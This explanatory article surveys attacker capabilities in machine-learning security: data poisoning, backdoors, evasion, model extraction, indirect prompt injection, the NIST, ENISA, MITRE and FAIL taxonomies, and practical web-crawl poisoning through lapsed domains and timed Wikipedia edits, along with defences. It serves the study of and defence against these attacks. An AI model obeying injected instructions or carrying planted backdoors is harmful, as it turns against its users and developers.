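# Attacker control over training data, queries and inputs in machine learning security

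## What attacker capability means in machine learning security

Machine learning security is the study of how people can deliberately make a learned system misbehave, and how to stop them. A learned system gets its behaviour from examples rather than hand-written rules. A spam filter learns from labelled emails, an image classifier from labelled photographs, and a language model from a very large body of text. This allows attacks that ordinary software does not face. An attacker may change what a spam filter learns by adding emails to its training set or, without that access, may reword a message until the trained filter lets it through. The field grew out of this second kind of attack, and Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace it to papers on spam filtering from 2004.

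Whether either attack is possible depends on what the attacker can do, so a claim about an attack or a defence needs a threat model, a stated set of assumptions about the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal might be to cause a particular wrong answer, make the system too unreliable to use, or see private information. The attacker may know everything about the system (a "white-box" attack), almost nothing (a "black-box" attack), or something in between. Capabilities are what the attacker can alter, submit or receive.

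A security claim is hard to test without a written threat model. If a designer says only that an image classifier is "robust", an attacker who may swap a photograph of a cat for one of a dog can refute the claim every time, but this shows nothing useful about the classifier. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask designers to state limits on the attacker, and ask attackers to respect them. An attack outside those limits can be useful research, but it does not break the defence. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) warns that even when the threat model is clear, its hypothetical attacker may bear no resemblance to the people who attack deployed systems.

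### Reading is not altering

An attacker can have full knowledge of a model's training data without the capability to change it. The Allen Institute for AI released every data point used to build its Olmo 3 family of language models, including a main training set of 5.93 trillion tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). An attacker with enough disk space can read all of this data, but the training run is over, so editing a downloaded copy does nothing to the finished model.

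Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, note that access to training data can be crucial to stronger attacks even when the attacker cannot modify the data. For example, an attacker can train a stand-in model on the same data, develop an attack against it, and then try that attack on the original model. Biggio and Roli describe this method even for attackers who have only similar data.

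An attacker can also have some capability but very little knowledge. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), the attacker posts comments on public web pages in the hope that they end up in a training set. This attacker does not know which pages the developer will collect, and never sees the dataset, the training code or the model's parameters.

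Partial capability needs to be measured separately. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) distinguishes what an attacker knows (the features, the algorithm, the training examples) from "leverage", which is the set of input features the attacker can modify. In its experiments, attacks developed on a stand-in model worked on the real target much less often when the simulated attacker could not change some features. Above a certain level of leverage, though, the success rate did not fall at all, so an attacker may not need to control every feature.

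Queries do not fit neatly into either knowledge or capability. Querying a model does not change it, and the answer adds to what the attacker knows, so Carlini and colleagues treat a limited number of queries as a degree of knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues instead list query access as a capability. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts both knowledge and computing effort as capability. One practical reason to count queries as capability is that a model's owner can meter them, which is not possible with outsiders' knowledge.

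### One model, from crawl to conversation

A language model goes through several stages, and outsiders have different access to each. Olmo 3 is a useful example because its developers published the numbers for these stages.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. For Olmo 3, 76.1% of those tokens came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents and had 9.7 billion left after filtering and removing duplicates. So anyone who can write on a public web page can add text to the documents that enter this process, but that text may be removed before training.

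Next comes a shorter stage, which the developers call midtraining, on about 100 billion tokens. Some of these are from better-quality web pages. Another 5.9% are question-and-answer text that the developers had a model generate from Reddit, so what strangers write there can also enter the training data indirectly. Such rewriting removes only some planted text. When Graf and colleagues put several types of planted text through synthetic rewriting, it removed the unnatural strings but preserved roughly two-thirds of the planted claims about the world.

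The next stage is fine-tuning, in which the model learns from prompts paired with good answers. The fine-tuning set for the chat version of Olmo 3 holds 2,152,112 prompts, of which 302,406 (about 14%) come from WildChat, a collection of real people's conversations with chatbots. Ettinger and colleagues replaced answers by older models with answers from a newer one, GPT-4.1, so an outsider whose conversation ended up in the set may have written the prompt but did not control the answer.

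Attackers have other ways to supply fine-tuning data. Companies sell fine-tuning as a hosted service, and the customer uploads the examples. Developers also buy data from outside contractors, and *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) points out that attackers could infiltrate those contractors.

Once the model is in use, anyone with access can send it queries. The chat version of Olmo 3 also learned to use tools, partly from about 6,600 recorded runs in which another model searched the web and fetched pages. A model deployed with such tools reads text written by strangers while it is talking with a user. Planting instructions for the model in one of those pages is called indirect prompt injection.

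An attacker can tamper with the physical surroundings of a car or a robot, but not of Olmo 3, which handles only text. Vassilev and colleagues mention stop signs that vision systems misclassified as speed limit signs. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of models that act in the world, lists physical proximity as one way attackers' capabilities differ.

### The basic attacks

Data poisoning means adding or changing training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. The damage may be general, such as lower accuracy everywhere, or confined to a few chosen cases.

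A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model, commonly by poisoning, and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. The model behaves normally on every other input, so ordinary testing can miss the backdoor. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training data and test data. That holds when the attacker must insert the trigger personally, but less well for language models, where the trigger can be a phrase that innocent users type anyway. For example, one attacker goal that Graf and colleagues consider is to make a model answer with nonsense whenever people ask about a certain topic.

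In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input at the time of use so that the model gets it wrong, without changing the model itself. For example, a spammer might reword an email so that a spam filter lets it through.

In model extraction, or model stealing, the attacker sends queries to a model and uses the answers to build a copy of it or to work out how its owner designed it. The attacker does not change the model or its training data.

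### Turning a capability into a constraint

All of these have the same mathematical skeleton. In slightly simplified notation, Biggio and Roli write the attacker's task as

$$\max_{D' \in \Phi(D)} A(D', \theta).$$

The attacker starts from data $D$ and alters it to produce $D'$. The score $A$ measures how well $D'$ serves the attacker's goal, and $\theta$ is what the attacker knows. The attacker's capability determines $\Phi(D)$, the set of altered versions the attacker can produce, so a stronger attacker has a larger $\Phi(D)$.

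For poisoning, let $n$ be the number of examples in the finished training set, $C$ the clean ones, $P$ the attacker's, and $|P|$ the number of examples in $P$. The attacker controls at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the total:

$$\max_{|P| \le \varepsilon n} A(w^*) \quad \text{where} \quad w^* = \arg\min_{w} \mathcal{L}(C \cup P,\, w).$$

Here $w$ is the model's parameters, $\mathcal{L}$ is the error that training is meant to reduce, and $w^*$ is the trained model. One optimisation is nested inside another because the attacker has to choose $P$ before the developer trains on it. The attacker in *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoned fine-tuning, adds $M$ poisoned pairs to $N$ clean ones, so $n = N + M$ and the poisoned share is $M/(N+M)$. On a set the size of Olmo 3's fine-tuning prompts, a share of 0.1% would allow 2,152 poisoned examples. Other work, including *Poisoning Attacks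 on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, limits $|P|$ directly, so the share depends on the size of the dataset.

In model extraction, the attacker is limited to $Q$ queries. The attacker sends inputs $x_1, \dots, x_q$ with $q \le Q$ to a model $f$, receives $f(x_1), \dots, f(x_q)$, and trains a copy $g$ on these pairs. The score is how often $g$ agrees with $f$ on new inputs. Each query can depend on the answers to earlier ones, so $Q$ well-chosen queries may be as informative as many more random ones. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers judge these attacks by both the number of queries used and the faithfulness of the copy.

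For evasion, let $x$ be the original input, $y$ its correct label, $\delta$ the attacker's change and $\Delta$ the set of allowed changes:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(f(x + \delta),\, y).$$

$L$ measures how wrong the model's output is. $\Delta$ usually contains every change below a certain size, as measured by an $L_p$ norm (a way of assigning one length to a long list of numbers). Papers usually write that size limit as $\varepsilon$ too, so $\varepsilon$ means a share of the data in work on poisoning and a distance in work on evasion. $\Delta$ can also be defined by something other than size. Biggio and Roli give the examples of an attacker who can repaint an object but not the wall behind it, and one who can add instructions to a malicious program but not remove any, since the program still has to work.

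The maximum is more appropriate than an average over random changes because an attacker does not test at random. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure.

The maximum is also the method's weak point, because researchers usually cannot compute it. They instead run the best attack they have, and its success is only a lower bound on what the capability allows. Biggio and Roli give an example. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive strategy worked on 0.025% of the malicious files they tried. They attributed this to the detector's nonlinear design. Biggio and colleagues then evaded such classifiers by following the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input changes the output fastest. Šrndić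 and Laskov later used the same attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all, so the low success rate in the original test had reflected the weakness of the attack used.

Expressing the limit as a number allows a fairer test, because the limit can then be varied. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against attack strength (more poisoned points, larger $\delta$), since the classifier that is most accurate without an attack may become less accurate than others as the strength rises. They also correct a common misreading by explaining that the limit is a maximum and that an attacker has no reason to stay far below it.

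### Four questions for any case

*Physical AI* cautions against comparing attack success rates across threat models, because a backdoor that fires on cue and a printed patch that makes a robot fumble measure different risks. To see whether two threat models match on capability, it helps to put the same four questions to each:

1. What kind of thing can the attacker change?
2. How much of it?
3. How freely?
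4. With what certainty does the change reach the model?

The symbols above mostly cover the second question. The third is more about the shape of the allowed set than its size. For example, the PoisonForge attacker writes both halves of each training pair, whereas the WildChat user writes only a prompt. Access also comes in levels. Grosse and colleagues observe that research tends to treat it as present or absent, when in practice an employee, a client and a member of the public each have access to different things.

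The fourth question gets the least attention, though its answer can matter far more than the others. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attempt to plant a comment on a page sampled from a web crawl has about a 0.13% chance of getting text into a finished training set. Most attempts fail because only 3.4% of the sampled pages had comments; a comment already in place has about a 4% chance of getting in. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, an attacker who wants $m$ documents in the set needs about $m/p$ attempts, or roughly 770 per document. A formula that starts by assuming the attacker controls $\varepsilon n$ examples leaves out this work.

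| Case | Kind of thing | How much | How freely | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on public web pages | Pretraining text | As many pages as the attacker can post to | Any wording that gets past the filters | About 0.13% per page tried |
| Poisoned pairs in a fine-tuning set | Prompts and answers | $M$ pairs among $N + M$ | Full choice of both halves, none over their order | Assumed |
| Queries to a hosted model | Submitted inputs | $Q$ queries | Whatever the interface accepts | Near certain until the owner blocks the account |
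| Altered pixels | An input at the time of use | $\delta$ in $\Delta$ | Each pixel separately | Assumed |

The assumption in the last row often goes unstated. Carlini and colleagues note that research on altered images commonly lets the attacker set pixel values directly. A person placing a sticker at the roadside cannot do that, because distance, daylight and the camera lens all affect the pixels that the sticker produces.

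## How NIST, ENISA and academic taxonomies list attacker capabilities

Researchers and public agencies have drawn up taxonomies of attacks on machine learning, partly because the same term is often used for different kinds of attacker. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* gives the example of two papers that both describe a "black-box" attacker. In one, the attacker knows every feature the target model uses, while in the other, the attacker has only the raw data from which the developer computes those features.

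The taxonomies mostly deal with the first of the four questions about an attacker's capability, which is what kind of thing the attacker can change. They differ a lot in how they treat the other three (amount, freedom and certainty), and some leave these out entirely.

### Before or after training

The oldest distinction is whether an attack happens during or after training. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Marco Barreno and colleagues called this axis influence, the first of three they used to sort attacks. A causative attack changes what the model learns, through some control over the training data. An exploratory attack targets the finished model, for example by probing it with inputs. The other two axes describe the attacker's aims, which are whether to target particular inputs or any input, and whether to get harmful items accepted or make the system too unreliable to use.

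Biggio and Roli kept the influence axis and added a second part to capability, the limits that the application puts on the attacker's changes to the data. They call attackers causative if they can manipulate both training and test data, and exploratory if they can manipulate only test data. Influence and these limits together determine $\Phi(D)$.

ENISA's *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021), a guide from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, still gives Barreno's term "causative attacks" as another name for poisoning. But an axis with only two values, causative and exploratory, groups together attackers with different capabilities. A contractor who writes a tenth of a fine-tuning set and a stranger whose single comment ended up in a web crawl are both causative. A customer who queries a language model and a person who plants instructions on a page the model will read are both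 exploratory.

### Kinds of control

Vassilev and colleagues divide attacker capabilities more finely. They list six for predictive AI, which assigns labels or numbers to inputs, and four for generative AI, which produces text, images and similar content.

| Capability | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Insert or modify training samples | Insert or modify training samples |
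| Model control | Put a hidden trigger into the parameters, or send malicious updates in federated learning | Change the parameters, for example through a public fine-tuning API or open weights |
| Query access | Submit queries and receive labels or confidence scores | Submit queries, with varying control over the generation and varying detail in the answer |
| Testing data control | Alter inputs to the deployed model | Not listed |
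| Label limit | The attacker cannot choose training labels | Not listed |
| Source code control | Alter the training code or a library it uses | Not listed |
| Resource control | Not listed | Modify documents or web pages that the model will read while running |

(In federated learning, many clients train one model together, and each sends its own updates to a central server. So a single client gets some direct influence over the parameters, which is unusual.)

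The label limit is the only entry in the predictive list that restricts the attacker instead of adding a capability. It would be more natural to list label control as the capability and say that a clean-label attacker lacks it, though this would convey the same information. Either way, the entry distinguishes poisoning attackers who control labels from those who don't.

The predictive list comes with a diagram that connects each attack to the capabilities it needs. It shows, for example, that an attacker can plant a backdoor through the source code instead of the training data, which is a particular danger when a company hands its training to an outside firm with more computing power. A developer can also use the diagram to see which attacks become impossible when the attacker loses a capability. According to Vassilev and colleagues, attackers use query access for black-box evasion, for energy-latency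 attacks (inputs that make a model use a great deal of time or power), and for any privacy attack that does not start from inside knowledge of the model. A company that lets no outsider query its model makes all of these much harder, but does nothing to prevent poisoning.

### What changes for generative AI

The most useful change in the generative list is that it drops testing data control and adds resource control. For an image classifier, whoever supplies the picture usually supplies the whole input. For an application built on a language model, several people write parts of the input. The developer writes a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation), the user writes a message, and the application may fetch documents that strangers wrote. Under the generative list, an attacker who is the user has query access, and one who wrote a fetched document has resource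 control.

The distinction would matter less if models could reliably treat documents only as data. Vassilev and colleagues explain that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, so a stranger can write an instruction where the application expects only data. They compare this to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for something like a name.

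The description of query access is also more detailed than before. Access varies with how far the user can steer the generation, for example by changing the temperature (how random the output is) or adding a bias to a chosen token's score, and with how much comes back, such as whether the answer includes token probabilities. Neither list separates attackers by the number of queries they may send, so an attacker limited to ten queries has the same capability as one limited to ten million.

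Dropping source code control matters less because Vassilev and colleagues treat the generative AI supply chain separately and note that AI inherits the weaknesses of ordinary software, including its dependence on other people's code. Dropping the label limit is harder to defend. In fine-tuning data, the answer serves as the label, but the generative list assigns the same capability, training data control, to a WildChat user who writes only prompts and a contractor who also writes the answers.

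An attacker can also have the opposite restriction and control only the label. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers and the developer trains the model on their judgements, so a malicious rater who only ranks answers chooses the label but none of the text. Vassilev and colleagues note that developers may deliberately take data for this stage, and for instruction tuning, from a large number of people. Attackers can therefore have at least as many degrees of label control in generative AI as in predictive AI, but the list of capabilities for generative AI includes none of them.

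### Fine-tuning services under model control

The generative AI entry for model control gives two examples, public fine-tuning APIs and openly accessible weights. An attacker who downloads a model's weights can set any parameter to any value, while a customer of a fine-tuning service uploads examples that the provider's training run turns into new parameters. The classification seems to depend on what changes as a result of the attacker's actions, because classifying by what the attacker alters directly would put the fine-tuning customer under training data control.

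Vassilev and colleagues link model control to what they call fine-tuning circumvention, in which the attacker removes a model's refusals or other safety behaviour. It is reasonable to compare this with altering a downloaded model, because the attacker is the customer and wants the altered model for personal use. In ordinary poisoning, by contrast, the attacker contributes part of a dataset and somebody else suffers the consequences.

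A provider can inspect an uploaded file before training on it and refuse the job, but it can't inspect what a stranger does to downloaded weights. A threat model that lists only "model control" therefore omits what matters most to the provider, which is whether it has a chance to stop the attack before training.

### Why the lists have no amounts

Neither list gives quantities. The attacker with training data control "might take control of a subset of the training data", and that subset could be one example or half the dataset. Elsewhere in the taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues say that poisoning a generative model may be practical because it needs a relatively small portion of the data, but they are describing attacks there, not attacker capabilities.

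The taxonomy probably leaves out amounts deliberately. Its purpose is to give standards bodies and later guides a common vocabulary, and a sensible amount depends on the system. A limit of 1,000 poisoned examples would be high for a hospital's dataset but very low for a web crawl. As a result, a paper can use the standard terms correctly without giving readers enough information to judge whether its attacker is realistic.

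### Threats and vulnerabilities at ENISA

ENISA does not list attacker capabilities. It wanted to help project teams choose security measures, so it identified threats, then vulnerabilities, and then 37 security controls. It started from its 2020 AI threat landscape, reviewed more than 200 documents, and mapped the resulting threats to assets such as data, tools and environments.

There are six threats:

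- evasion
- "oracle" attacks, in which someone explores a model by sending crafted inputs and observing the outputs
- poisoning
- disclosure of the model or its data
- compromise of the application's components
- failure or malfunction of the application

ENISA lists seven sub-threats under these. Two of them, human error and a project team's failure to report an incident, need no attacker. ENISA also marks the stages of a ten-stage life cycle at which each threat is likely to occur. It marks poisoning at eight stages and evasion at one.

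The vulnerabilities also include attacker capabilities, described from the defender's side. One vulnerability behind evasion is "inputs totally controlled by the attacker". One behind poisoning is the "use of uncontrolled data", meaning data that somebody other than the developer controls. This wording helps a project team because it can stop using uncontrolled data but can do little about the attacker's resources.

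However, it is a poor way to describe an attacker. "Totally controlled" does not describe an attacker who can change only some parts of an input. Another vulnerability is that the outputs give "too much information about the model", with no indication of how much is too much. This vulnerability is listed five times, under oracle attacks, component compromise, data disclosure, model disclosure, and the crafting of adversarial examples with inside knowledge. A list of capabilities could cover most of this with one entry for query access and what it returns.

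ENISA lists label modification, in which the attacker corrupts the labels of training data, as a sub-threat of poisoning. It limits this sub-threat to supervised learning, where every training example comes with a label. The matching vulnerability is the use of unreliable sources to label data. The guide has no separate category for clean-label attacks, which leave all the labels correct, so they fall under poisoning in general. The limit to supervised learning also fits language model pretraining poorly, because the person who writes a text also writes the next word that the model has to predict.

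### Access in MITRE ATLAS

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from a US non-profit research organisation, which still revises it. The release of July 2026 has 16 tactics, which are the things an attacker tries to achieve along the way, and a much larger number of techniques for achieving them. One tactic is gaining access to a model, and it has four techniques:

- **Inference API access:** the attacker sends inputs to the model through its ordinary interface.
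- **AI-enabled product or service:** the attacker uses a product that has the model inside it, and may learn about the model from logs or metadata.
- **Physical environment access:** the attacker changes the surroundings from which the model's data comes.
- **Full model access:** the attacker has complete knowledge of the architecture and parameters.

Only the third of these consists purely of altering something. Full access gives the attacker knowledge of the model rather than the ability to change it, and lets them develop and test an attack offline, where the owner is unlikely to notice. MITRE has separate techniques for manipulating a model and for poisoning its training data, so "access" in this catalogue mostly means reaching a model or seeing inside it.

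The catalogue's entry for data poisoning covers adding, removing and modifying samples, altering labels, and manipulating the process that collects data or feedback. It also covers fine-tuning data, while the entry for model poisoning includes fine-tuning as one method. Uploading a malicious file to a fine-tuning service therefore fits both entries, so the catalogue does not require the choice between them that Vassilev and colleagues had to make.

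MITRE also rates the maturity of each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized, which none of the other schemes does. It rates training data poisoning, access through an API and direct prompt injection as "realized", and physical access and indirect prompt injection as "demonstrated". These ratings describe an attack's track record rather than an attacker's resources, but they give readers some reason not to treat every entry as equally likely.

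Regular revision also affects which attacks a taxonomy lists. MITRE added prompt injection in October 2023 and the poisoning of retrieval systems, which fetch documents for a language model to use in its answers, in March 2025. ENISA's guide includes neither because it dates from 2021.

### Writable features and budgets

The FAIL model comes closest to putting amounts into a taxonomy. Its letters stand for three kinds of knowledge (features, algorithm and instances) and for leverage. In symbols, for an input $\mathbf{x} = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$,

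$$R = \{x_i : x_i \text{ is readable}\}, \qquad W = \{x_i : x_i \text{ is writable}\}.$$

$R$ is feature knowledge and $W$ is leverage. Neither set has to contain the other. An attacker may know that a malware detector uses a program's reputation score but be unable to change it. An attacker may also change a feature without knowing that it exists, by changing something it depends on.

Vassilev and colleagues cite FAIL as a framework for "gray-box" (partial-knowledge) attacks. That description fits three of its letters, which concern the attacker's knowledge. The fourth, which has no equivalent in the NIST lists, concerns control. A reader who knows FAIL only from that citation would therefore miss the part most relevant to capability.

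One experiment illustrates leverage with a system that predicts which software flaws criminals will exploit, using Twitter posts and entries in vulnerability databases. The attacker can post tweets but cannot edit the databases, so $W$ contains only the features based on tweets. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* points out that the attacker cannot change even these features one at a time, because posting tweets to change how often a word appears also changes the features that count tweets.

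FAIL separates an attacker's budget from its leverage. Budget is a limit on quantity, such as the largest number of poisoned examples or, for evasion, the largest number of queries. Leverage is how freely the attacker can change features. The separation is useful because an attacker might control every feature of three examples, or a few features of a thousand. According to the paper, an attacker with partial leverage may have to craft more poisoned examples to get the same effect. Restricting one may therefore only lead the attacker to use more of the other.

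StingRay, the poisoning attack in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, has both a minimum and a maximum number of poisoned examples. The attack fails with too few, so it makes more than it needs in case the victim discards some before training. No other scheme here comes closer to addressing how certain an attacker can be that the examples will be used for training, but StingRay only adds a safety margin and doesn't estimate how many examples will remain.

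No letter in FAIL stands for control over labels. The paper instead makes it an extra assumption of StingRay that an "oracle" outside the attacker's control assigns every label. The oracle could be an antivirus service for malware or a human annotator for photographs. The attacker can only choose examples that should already receive the desired label and alter them slightly. If an altered example resembles the attacker's target too closely, the oracle may give it a different label, making it useless for the attack. Lack of control over labels therefore also limits how freely the attacker can change the rest of the example.

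The model is also useful for checking papers. For each dimension, *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* asks whether an attack's threat model states a limit, answering "yes", "omitted" or "irrelevant". An evasion attack by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues gets a "yes" for the algorithm, because they say the attacker must know the victim's model and its parameters. It gets "irrelevant" for instances, because the attack does not use the victim's training set, and "omitted" for features, which they never discuss. Most taxonomies have no way to record omissions, although unstated assumptions are often what make an attacker unrealistic.

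### Two attacks under each scheme

Two invented cases show how much of a concrete attacker each scheme can describe.

The first example is a clean-label backdoor in an image classifier. Suppose an attacker adds 50 photographs of dogs, each with a small mark in the corner, to a training set of 50,000 images. Annotators correctly label them as dogs. If the attack works, the classifier learns to associate the mark with dogs, and the attacker can later put the mark on a photograph of a cat to have it classified as a dog.

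The second is an indirect prompt injection. The attacker adds a paragraph of instructions to a web page. When a user's question leads an assistant to fetch the page, the model follows the attacker's instructions.

| Scheme | Clean-label image backdoor | Indirect prompt injection | What the scheme leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues | Causative | Exploratory | Labels, and who writes which part of an input |
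| Biggio and Roli | Causative, with limits on the changes | Exploratory, with limits on the changes | Standard names for the limits |
| *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* | All pixels of the attacker's photographs are writable; budget of 50 examples | One part of the input is writable | Labels, except as an extra assumption |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Training data control, testing data control and label limit | Resource control | All amounts |
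| ENISA | Poisoning, through uncontrolled data | No good match; evasion is nearest | That the labels are correct; that a third party wrote the text |
| MITRE | Training data poisoning, then insertion of a trigger | Indirect prompt injection, and poisoning of a retrieval system if the page is in its index | Who chose the labels; all amounts |

Vassilev and colleagues best describe the kinds of control in the backdoor attack. They say that the attacker acts once on the training data and once on the test photograph, and that someone else chose the labels. MITRE also lists both acts, as separate techniques, but it restricts trigger insertion to predictive AI, even though language models can have triggers too. Neither description would change if the attacker had 5,000 photographs instead of 50, but the budget in FAIL would, and so would Biggio and Roli's $\Phi(D)$ if it were written out in full.

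The injection fits badly into schemes designed for classifiers. ENISA defines evasion as the search for small perturbations of an input that greatly change the output, but a paragraph of new instructions is not a small perturbation. The vulnerability that best describes the injection is the use of uncontrolled data, which ENISA lists under poisoning and denial of service but not under evasion. FAIL can describe the injected paragraph as the writable part of the input. However, its other dimensions assume a model with a definite set of features and a labelled training set, which are not much use for describing someone who edits a web page.

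MITRE's four kinds of access do not cover the injection either. An attacker who edits a web page may never query the model, see its parameters, use the product or have physical access to anything. The attack requires only the ability to edit the page, although access to the model would help the attacker test the wording beforehand.

None of the schemes records the probability that an attacker's change reaches the model. The people who collect the training set may reject some of the marked photographs, and the assistant may never fetch the page. MITRE mentions that an attacker can write a document so that it always comes up for a particular query, which would make it more likely to reach the model, but the catalogue has no field for that probability.

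A threat model can combine the schemes. One for the backdoor might state that the attacker submits up to 50 photographs to a set of about 50,000, sets every pixel in them, chooses none of the labels, gets each photograph accepted with probability $p$, and can later put the mark on one test photograph. These kinds of control are on NIST's predictive list, and the budget and the writable pixels come from FAIL. The value of $p$ is not in any taxonomy and can be found only by studying how the dataset's collectors choose their photographs.

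## How much of a web crawl an outsider can write to

The inclusion probability of text that an outsider posts on the web is the chance that it ends up in the finished training corpus (the data on which a developer trains a model). Estimates range from practically zero for text in advertisements to near certainty for text that someone posts after leasing the right abandoned web address.

### From web page to training text

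A pretraining corpus usually starts with a crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves the code it receives. Many developers skip this step and download pages that Common Crawl has already saved. They then run the pages through several programs:

- Text extraction keeps the main text and drops menus, scripts and other page furniture.
- Deduplication removes repeated documents.
- Language identification keeps the languages the developer wants.
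- Quality filters apply simple rules, for example on length or repetition, and often a trained classifier that scores each page.

Developers extract, filter and deduplicate crawled pages in different orders, and the amount of text they remove also varies. *RefinedGAW* (2026) describes a dataset of German academic web pages built from 1.88 billion saved pages. Text extraction and a minimum length of about 300 characters removed 58% of them. Exact deduplication then removed 86% of the rest, which left 111 million texts. The developers also set their extractor to leave out comments, so an outsider's comment on one of these pages had little chance of entering the dataset.

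An outsider has indirect control over a web crawl's contents. A site's owner decides whether strangers can post, the crawler's operator decides which pages to fetch, and the developer decides what to keep.

### Buying lapsed domains

Hundreds of papers on poisoning assume that the attacker can already change the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an attacker could gain that ability. One way is through datasets distributed as lists of links. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million links to images, each with a caption. Storing and redistributing the images would be expensive and raise privacy and copyright problems, so users download them from the original sites.

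The owners of those sites only lease their domain names. When an owner stops paying, anybody can take over the name and serve a different image from the old link. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and a later downloader see different content at the same address. They counted how many images were on expired domains, and how many of those an attacker could control for $1,000:

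| Dataset | Release | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Available for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |

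Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are vulnerable too. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on the day of its release and found that an attacker could already control 0.1% of it for under $1,000. Its maintainers had spent nearly a year collecting the links, and some of the early domains expired before they finished. At 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, cost $60 a year.

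The attacker can change the images but not the captions, and can get some of the same effect as writing captions by replacing images whose captions already contain the right words. Carlini and colleagues tested this by training an image model on their own copy of LAION-400M, in which they had replaced 1,000 such images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, for each target. The model gave the chosen picture the intended wrong label for 60% of the targets. In a second test, a safety filter flagged a harmless picture as unsafe for 90% of the targets.

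The attack only reaches people who download the dataset after the domain changes hands. Carlini and colleagues leased six domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned, including at least ten a month for LAION-400M. They also looked for evidence of earlier attacks by searching CC-3M and LAION-400M for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. They found nothing malicious. The one suspicious domain in CC-3M belonged to a speculator showing advertisements.

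### What a hash check can catch

Carlini and colleagues proposed that maintainers publish a cryptographic hash of every image, a short code computed from the file that in practice changes if the file does. The downloader recomputes the hash and discards images that do not match. NIST (2025) recommends the same check. Six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, now come with hashes, and Carlini and colleagues added a hash verification option to the most popular download tool.

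Harmless changes to an image also alter its hash. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 download of CC-3M with one from 2023. Of the original 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million had the same hash, so a strict check would discard about 62% of the images still online. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes such as resizing, would keep more of them, but attackers can design images that fool it. LAION-400M's maintainers made the check optional because many users prefer an accurate model to a secure one. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

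A hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since the maintainer first saved it, so a file that was already malicious passes the check. This matters for Common Crawl, which distributes the saved pages themselves, so an attacker has to write to them before the crawler visits. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that there is no trusted earlier copy of the web to compare these pages with.

### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

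Wikipedia distributes regular snapshots of the whole encyclopedia. Its editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time rarely gets into one. However, Carlini and colleagues found that they could predict when the snapshot program would copy a given article, usually to within about half an hour. In an attack they call frontrunning, someone edits the article shortly before that time, and the edit stays in the snapshot even if an editor soon removes it from the live site.

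They made no edits themselves and estimated the chance of success from the public edit history. An edit fails if it comes after the program has copied the article, or if an editor reverts it first. In simplified notation, the share of successful edits over a set of articles $D$ is

$$\mathcal{A} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{i \in D} e_i (1 - r_i).$$

Here $e_i$ is 1 if the edit to article $i$ comes before the copy and 0 if it comes after, and $r_i$ is the probability that an editor reverts the edit before the copy. An earlier edit is more likely to precede the copy but gives editors longer to revert it. With the timing that best balanced these two effects, $\mathcal{A}$ was 6.5% for English Wikipedia.

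The 6.5% figure is best read as the chance that a single well-timed edit to Wikipedia succeeds. One attacker could not rewrite 6.5% of the site, because Wikipedia would block anyone who tried. The true chance is probably higher than 6.5%, because Carlini and colleagues used cautious bounds and allowed only one attempt per article.

The rate for Wikipedias in other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Snapshots of smaller Wikipedias finish sooner, so their timing is easier to predict.

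The defence is to require the attacker's text to stay up for longer to get into the snapshot. If the program copied articles in random order over 24 hours, and editors needed 2.5 hours to find malicious edits, about 89.5% of articles would be safe from them. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply later corrections from trusted editors. Carlini and colleagues estimate that editors would then catch 90% of the malicious edits, up from 50% with a window of five minutes. Neither change would help much with articles that few people watch.

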